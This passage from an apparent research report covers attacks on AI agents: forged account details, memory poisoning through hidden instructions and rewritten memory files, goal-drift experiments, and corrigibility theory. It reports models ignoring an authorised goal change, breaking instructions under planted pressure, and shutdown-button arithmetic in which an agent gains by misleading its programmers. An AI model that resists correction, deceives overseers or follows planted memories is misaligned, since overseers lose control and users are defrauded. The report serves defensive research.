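Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with models from three families. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14, while completing at most three percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent. That is a much smaller loss than in most tests of CaMeL and FIDES. But the version they tested can restore a call that the path check would have blocked, so it lacks the full guarantee that they proved for a stricter version. The path check can also miss a secret that the model has paraphrased or translated. In an adaptive test, none of 30 attacks outside the user's permissions succeeded, but with so few attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as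 about 10% (at 95% confidence).

### A false account number with a correct label

All these systems can correctly track where a value came from and still act on a false value. Suppose the finance manager asks the agent to pay the supplier's invoice to the account given in the supplier's latest email, and the policy accepts account numbers only from the supplier's own address. Mail servers can detect a forged sender address. But an attacker who has broken into the supplier's mail account can send a new account number from the genuine address. The label correctly names the supplier's address as the source, the policy allows the payment, and the attacker receives the money.

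Something similar happened in Garby and colleagues' tests. Only two of 1,296 attacks on their agent succeeded, both on the same task, in which the agent had to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without the exceptions that let a plan trust chosen data, the software blocked the payment, but it would also have blocked a legitimate bill. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was also of this kind, and CaMeL's developers consider that attack outside their threat model.

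Damage can also occur without a payment. Costa and colleagues point out that an email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person without breaking any rule. A false passage from a web search, like those in the Potemkin experiments, would also carry an accurate label naming the web as its source.

A policy could hold payments to any new account until an employee has called the supplier. The software can enforce the hold but can't verify the answer the employee gets.

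## Goal stability: long tasks, poisoned memory and pressure to drift

Labels and policies limit what an agent may do, but within those limits the agent must still pursue the task its principals assigned. This goal stability protects only the agent's goal, and an attacker can also use the environment to affect the agent's beliefs and the actions open to it.

Decision theory puts all three into one formula. After observing o, the agent picks the action a from the available set X that maximises

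Σₛ P(s | o) U(a, s).

Here s runs over the possible states of the world, P(s | o) is the probability the agent assigns to each state, and U(a, s) measures how well action a would serve the agent's goal in that state.

The finance manager's agent has to pay a supplier's invoice. A stream of emails about the company's shortage of cash might gradually shift its goal from paying suppliers to saving money, which changes U. The forged bank letter changes P, and the circle of links in the supplier's portal removes the payment page from X. Goal stability protects only U, so it helps against the emails but not against the letter or the links.

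Researchers can't read a separate U and P from a language model, so they have to infer a change of goal from behaviour, which can be difficult. An agent that stops paying suppliers may have adopted a new goal, or it may wrongly believe that the manager has frozen all payments. If it resumes payments once someone corrects the belief, its goal probably hadn't changed.

### Drift in a trading simulation

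Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. They had four models act as portfolio managers at a fictional investment firm. The system prompt set one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The available stocks fell into two groups, one for each goal, so the agent could not serve both. Each step was a trading quarter in which the agent checked prices and bought or sold stocks.

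The user's messages also contained pressure towards the other goal, such as news about more successful competitors or emails from unhappy investors. None of these texts ordered the agent to change its goal. Once an agent began to drift, it also received news articles that praised the new strategy.

The researchers compared each run with a baseline run without pressure. If the agent put a share φ_b of its available money into the right stocks in the baseline and a share φ_e under pressure, its drift score was

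φ_b − φ_e,

or zero if this was negative. An agent that went from 80% to 60% therefore scored 0.2.

When the system prompt simply stated the goal of maximising profits, the models' average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was to reduce emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The two more capable models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drifted furthest from the profit goal. But adding a few sentences telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the drift may therefore have come from how the models interpreted their instructions, since a manager whose investors object to pollution could reasonably conclude that the firm wants to pollute less.

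Pressure worked best when it appealed to values that developers train into their models, such as helpfulness. An email explaining how higher returns would help pension funds was more effective than a blunt demand.

In a harder test, the agent had to change course by itself. Its real goal was to reduce emissions, but the system prompt told it to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then switched to buying low-emission stocks in all 240 runs, including those with added pressure. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. The models failed more often by keeping unsuitable stocks than by buying new ones.

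Conversation length doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the drift, because most of it disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with an equally long message that repeated one token. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. They suspect that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, but the evidence is weak because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random strings also can't call its trading tools, so it gets a high drift score without having adopted another goal.

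### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used an even more explicit system prompt, and none of the newer models drifted noticeably during 30 steps of pressure.

The researchers then had each model take over a run from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. All the models continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so another run might have produced a different ranking. Unclear instructions also affected the results, since GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks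 the fund already owned.

Inherited drift was less common in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. In the version with pressure, every newer model except Qwen3-235B returned to this ranking after inheriting a history of putting the sickest patients first. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, so many people would prefer an agent that drifted, and the value of a high stability score depends on the goal.

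An attacker might exploit this weakness by planting a false record of past behaviour instead of a command. Menon and colleagues did not test this. Outsiders can rarely edit an agent's own earlier messages, but they may find it easier to edit a shared log or the notes one agent leaves for the next.

How well a model obeyed higher-ranking instructions was a poor predictor of how well it resisted drift. The Gemini models resisted indirect pressure well, but when the user openly contradicted the system prompt, they nearly always followed the user. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model outside the GPT family, yet it readily inherited drift. Developers can't assume that training a model on an instruction hierarchy will also make its goals stable.

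*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested pressure placed in a software project's comments, where an attacker could plausibly write. Three models each completed 12 programming tasks under an instruction that favoured one value over another. In one experiment, the instruction was to save time by relying on a stored login check, while the comments gave reasons to check again. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first but violated it in every run by the ninth task. The same model had kept to its goal in the trading simulation, so good results in one environment may not carry over to another.

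GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted towards security and privacy but rarely away from them. An attacker could therefore invent a security problem to make such an agent disobey a legitimate instruction. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, stopped anonymising some user data after reading comments that anonymisation made the results less accurate.

Saebo and colleagues counted violations, but a violation can result from a false belief as well as a new goal, so these violations don't prove that the agents' goals changed. The strongest comments said that outside auditors had found a breach of data protection law. An agent that believed this might break the instruction because it was still trying to serve the company.

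### Memory that outlasts a session

In these experiments, the pressure lasted only as long as the run. Persistent memory can make it last much longer. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many assistants save notes about their users and past work, then retrieve the relevant ones in later sessions. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe this with two equations, which in simplified form are

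M′ = M ∪ W(q, d, M)

y = G(q′, R(q′, M′)).

In the first session, the user makes a request and supplies a document, and the agent selects what to add to its memory. In a later session, the user makes a new request, and the model writes its reply using notes retrieved from that memory. The document is no longer in the model's input, but if an attacker used it to get a false note into memory, that note can still influence the reply.

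The assistant may also lose track of where a note came from, so a claim about the user's preferences on a stranger's web page can look, once stored, like something it learned from the user. *PerMIT* (2026) argues that defences which examine one turn at a time are therefore insufficient. It cites an attack called Trojan Hippo, in which a single tool result plants text that remains inactive until a later session. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that storing and retrieving notes liberally makes agents easier to poison but also better at long tasks, so restricting memory to prevent poisoning can hurt performance.

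Microsoft (2026) found numerous attempts by website owners to plant lasting product recommendations in assistants' memories. In its invented example, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. The button contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to remember a certain cloud provider as the best, and weeks later the assistant recommends that provider for a contract worth millions. The example doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

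### How often a false memory works

Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage of such an attack. They hid text in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code to try to make assistants store a false memory about the user. In 500 of the 700 cases, the false memory concerned the user's preferences or the assistant's conversation. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as a supposed wish to have all exported files uploaded to a certain address.

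The table shows how often each model stored the false memory when it controlled its own memory tool. For later requests to act on a related subject, the last two columns show how often a separate memory manager retrieved the false memory and how often the model acted on it once it had it.

| Model | Stored, conversation | Stored, actions | Retrieved, actions | Acted on, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
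| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Claude rarely stored false memories about actions, but it acted on 60% of those it retrieved, so its protection came mostly from not storing them. When later requests were on a related subject, the whole attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of conversation cases and 3% to 66% of action cases, depending on the model. When they were unrelated, it succeeded in at most 5%.

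The software around the model also mattered. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tool of a Claude or Gemini assistant. The researchers then tried 25 attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and each product stored the false memory in 24 cases. They chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so this result doesn't contradict Claude's lower rates in the table.

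The researchers then tested defences. A simple warning in the system prompt barely helped GPT-5.5, which still stored 94.6% of the false memories about conversation. A warning refined by an optimisation program cut this to 1.2%, but the rate rose to 15.2% when the attacker adapted to the new prompt. For Kimi K2.6, the same refined warning cut the rate from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the adaptive attacker raised it to 64.6%. When a simple warning was combined with markers around outside text, the adaptive attacker's success rate was about 3% for both models but 56.4% for DeepSeek. With the refined warning, the models still saved memories when users asked them to.

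### A fix in Claude Code

Developers can also limit the authority of stored notes. Researchers at Cisco found a way to poison the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In their demonstration, a user asked the agent to set up a downloaded project and approved the installation of a software package. The package's code rewrote the agent's memory files. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, so the attacker's text had the authority of the system prompt in every later session. The agent then recommended unsafe programming practices, such as storing a secret key in the source code, and gave no warning.

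Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Cisco reports that this significantly reduced the problem, but gives no success rate before or after. The attacker also had more access than in most environmental manipulation, because the attacker's code ran on the user's computer. Anthropic treats programs that a user runs as trusted and holds users responsible for checking what they install.

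In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, an article for the security organisation OWASP, a member of the Cisco team welcomed the fix but warned that other tools may still trust their memory files. AgentWorm, for example, spread through a settings file that agents loaded every time they started.

### How long the influence lasts

The design of the memory system strongly affects how often memory poisoning succeeds. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added a hostile instruction to one tool result in the first of several sessions, then counted how often an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna carried out the attacker's aim in later tasks. The agent did so in 8% to 21% of those tasks, depending on which of five memory systems it used. The range widened to 9% to 46% after a second model refined the instruction for each system.

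The memory system Graphiti had the lowest rate with the refined instruction. It nearly always stored the instruction but retrieved it in only about a third of later tasks, because it returns short facts about how things are related instead of full records. A-MEM, which searches whole notes, retrieved the instruction in more than 90% of tasks.

Older memories can crowd out a planted one. In longer runs that began with about 50 ordinary conversations in memory, the attacker succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks. But a stored instruction can take effect in any later task without further work by the attacker, and in the system with the 5.3% rate, the attacker succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

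An agent can also reinforce the instruction by obeying it. If it forwards an invoice to the attacker and saves a record of the task, its memory then contains both the instruction and an apparent precedent for following it. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such records can make a hostile instruction look like an established rule. This resembles the inherited drift in the trading simulation, where models continued another agent's mistakes.

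Goal stability offers little protection against many of these false memories. An assistant that wants only to do what its user wants will upload the files if it believes the user always wants this.

### Why a stable goal is not enough

We can use the forged bank letter to calculate how much an agent with an unchanging goal loses from a false belief. The agent must pay either the supplier's old account or the new one named in the letter. If it wrongly pays the new account, the loss is 20, because a thief gets the money. The loss is only 1 if it wrongly pays the old account, because the payment bounces and the supplier has to wait.

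If the supplier has really changed banks with probability p, the expected costs are

new account: 20(1 − p)

old account: p.

The new account is the better choice only if 20(1 − p) is less than p, so p, the probability of a real change, must exceed 20/21, or about 95.2%.

Suppose that, before the letter arrives, the agent gives a real change a probability of 1%. The odds are then 1 to 99. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio,

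L = P(letter | real change) / P(letter | no change).

To reach odds of 20 to 1, L must be more than 20 × 99 = 1,980. The letter must be about 1,980 times more likely to arrive if the change is real than if it isn't.

Few letters meet that standard. In the earlier example, one invoice in 100 came with a genuine notice and one in 200 with a forged one. If every real change produces a notice, L is 198, a tenth of what the agent needs. Given a notice, the probability of a real change is two in three, so paying the new account has an expected cost of about 6.7, compared with about 0.67 for paying the old one.

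Now suppose the agent believes that forged notices come with only one invoice in 10,000. It calculates a likelihood ratio of 9,900 and a 99% probability that the change is real, so it pays the new account. It estimates an expected loss of about 0.2, but the true expected loss is still 6.7. The agent has kept its goal and reasoned correctly from its beliefs, and its only mistake was to underestimate how common forgery is.

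A phone call to the supplier helps, but one call may not be enough. If the call gives the right answer 90% of the time and is independent of the letter, a "yes" multiplies the odds by nine, from 2:1 to 18:1, just short of the threshold. With 95% accuracy, a "yes" raises them to 38:1, which is enough.

An attacker can also use memory to reduce in advance how much evidence the agent will need. Suppose a planted note saying that the supplier plans to change banks raises the agent's initial estimate from 1% to 20%. The agent now needs a likelihood ratio of only 80 from the letter, so the ordinary letter, with a ratio of 198, is more than enough, even if neither the note nor the letter contains an instruction.

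### Stable goals and correction

Very stable goals can also be dangerous if the goal is wrong. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any rational system will try to protect its goal from modification. The agent judges every option by its current goal, and one of those options is to let someone change that goal. Suppose a machine cares only about playing chess and its owners want to make it play draughts too. The altered machine would play less chess, so the current machine has a reason to prevent the change. If U is the current goal and V the proposed one, then usually

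E[U | the agent pursues U] ≥ E[U | the agent pursues V].

Such an agent would have a reason to protect its goal from attackers, and the same reason to resist a change proposed by its developer. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) add in *Corrigibility* that this holds even if the agent knows its programmers gave it the wrong goal by mistake.

A corrigible agent tolerates or assists correction. It must let its programmers change it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and any new agents it builds must be corrigible too.

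Even making an agent accept a shutdown button is difficult. Suppose the agent gets a value of 10 for finishing its work and c for shutting down after someone presses the button, which has a 50% chance of happening. For a cost of 1 to its work, it can mislead its programmers and reduce that chance to 10%. The expected values are

leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c

mislead the programmers: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c.

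The agent does better by misleading them if c is below 7.75. If c is above 10.25, it would instead provoke a shutdown, using a similar trick that raises the chance of one to 90%. When c is 10, the agent doesn't care whether anyone presses the button. The safe range around that value narrows if the agent has to give up less to use these tricks.

An indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working or to stop an attacker from pressing it. Soares and colleagues considered several designs and found none that met all their requirements.

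This argument concerns agents that plan ahead and care about their future goals. The drift experiments provide little evidence that the tested models did so, since many of them gave up their goals easily. Menon and colleagues still warn that agents that resist drift more strongly may be less corrigible.

In one of the researchers' own experiments, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before they edited the system prompt to make lower emissions the goal. The change was authorised, although no new message announced it. The GPT and Gemini models switched. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched.

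Qwen3-235B inherited drift that nobody had authorised and ignored a change that its principal had made, while GPT-5.1 resisted the drift and accepted the change. Stability and correctability therefore did not conflict in this small set of models. Copying earlier behaviour could explain both of Qwen's failures. These results don't refute the argument about more capable agents that deliberately protect their goals.

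One reply to the argument is that an agent can use provenance to separate authorised changes to its goal from unauthorised ones. The agent would have a fixed rule to pursue whatever goal its principals have most recently set, so the goal could change while the rule stayed the same. The finance manager could cancel a payment, but a stranger could not do so by email. OpenAI's Model Spec works in roughly this way, since it gives authority to certain roles.

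The reply depends on the agent recognising its principals. In the role-spoofing experiments, Claude Opus 5 obeyed forged user messages about as often as real ones. In the Claude Code case, the attacker's text was in the system prompt, so a model that respected the hierarchy would have had more reason to follow it. Checking provenance also doesn't remove an agent's motive to keep its old goal, and an agent with that motive could treat every unwelcome correction as a forgery. Soares and colleagues want agents that never have an incentive to resist correction, because a clever agent with that incentive may find a way around restrictions.

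For an agent without that motive, the standard of proof can depend on what the change would do. Suppose a message orders the agent to stop a payment, and that obeying a forged order would do 1 unit of harm through delay, while ignoring a genuine one would do 20. The agent should then stop the payment if the probability that the order is genuine exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If the order is to pay a new account and the two harms are swapped, the probability must exceed 20/21, or about 95%. An attacker could exploit the lower standard to halt payments repeatedly.
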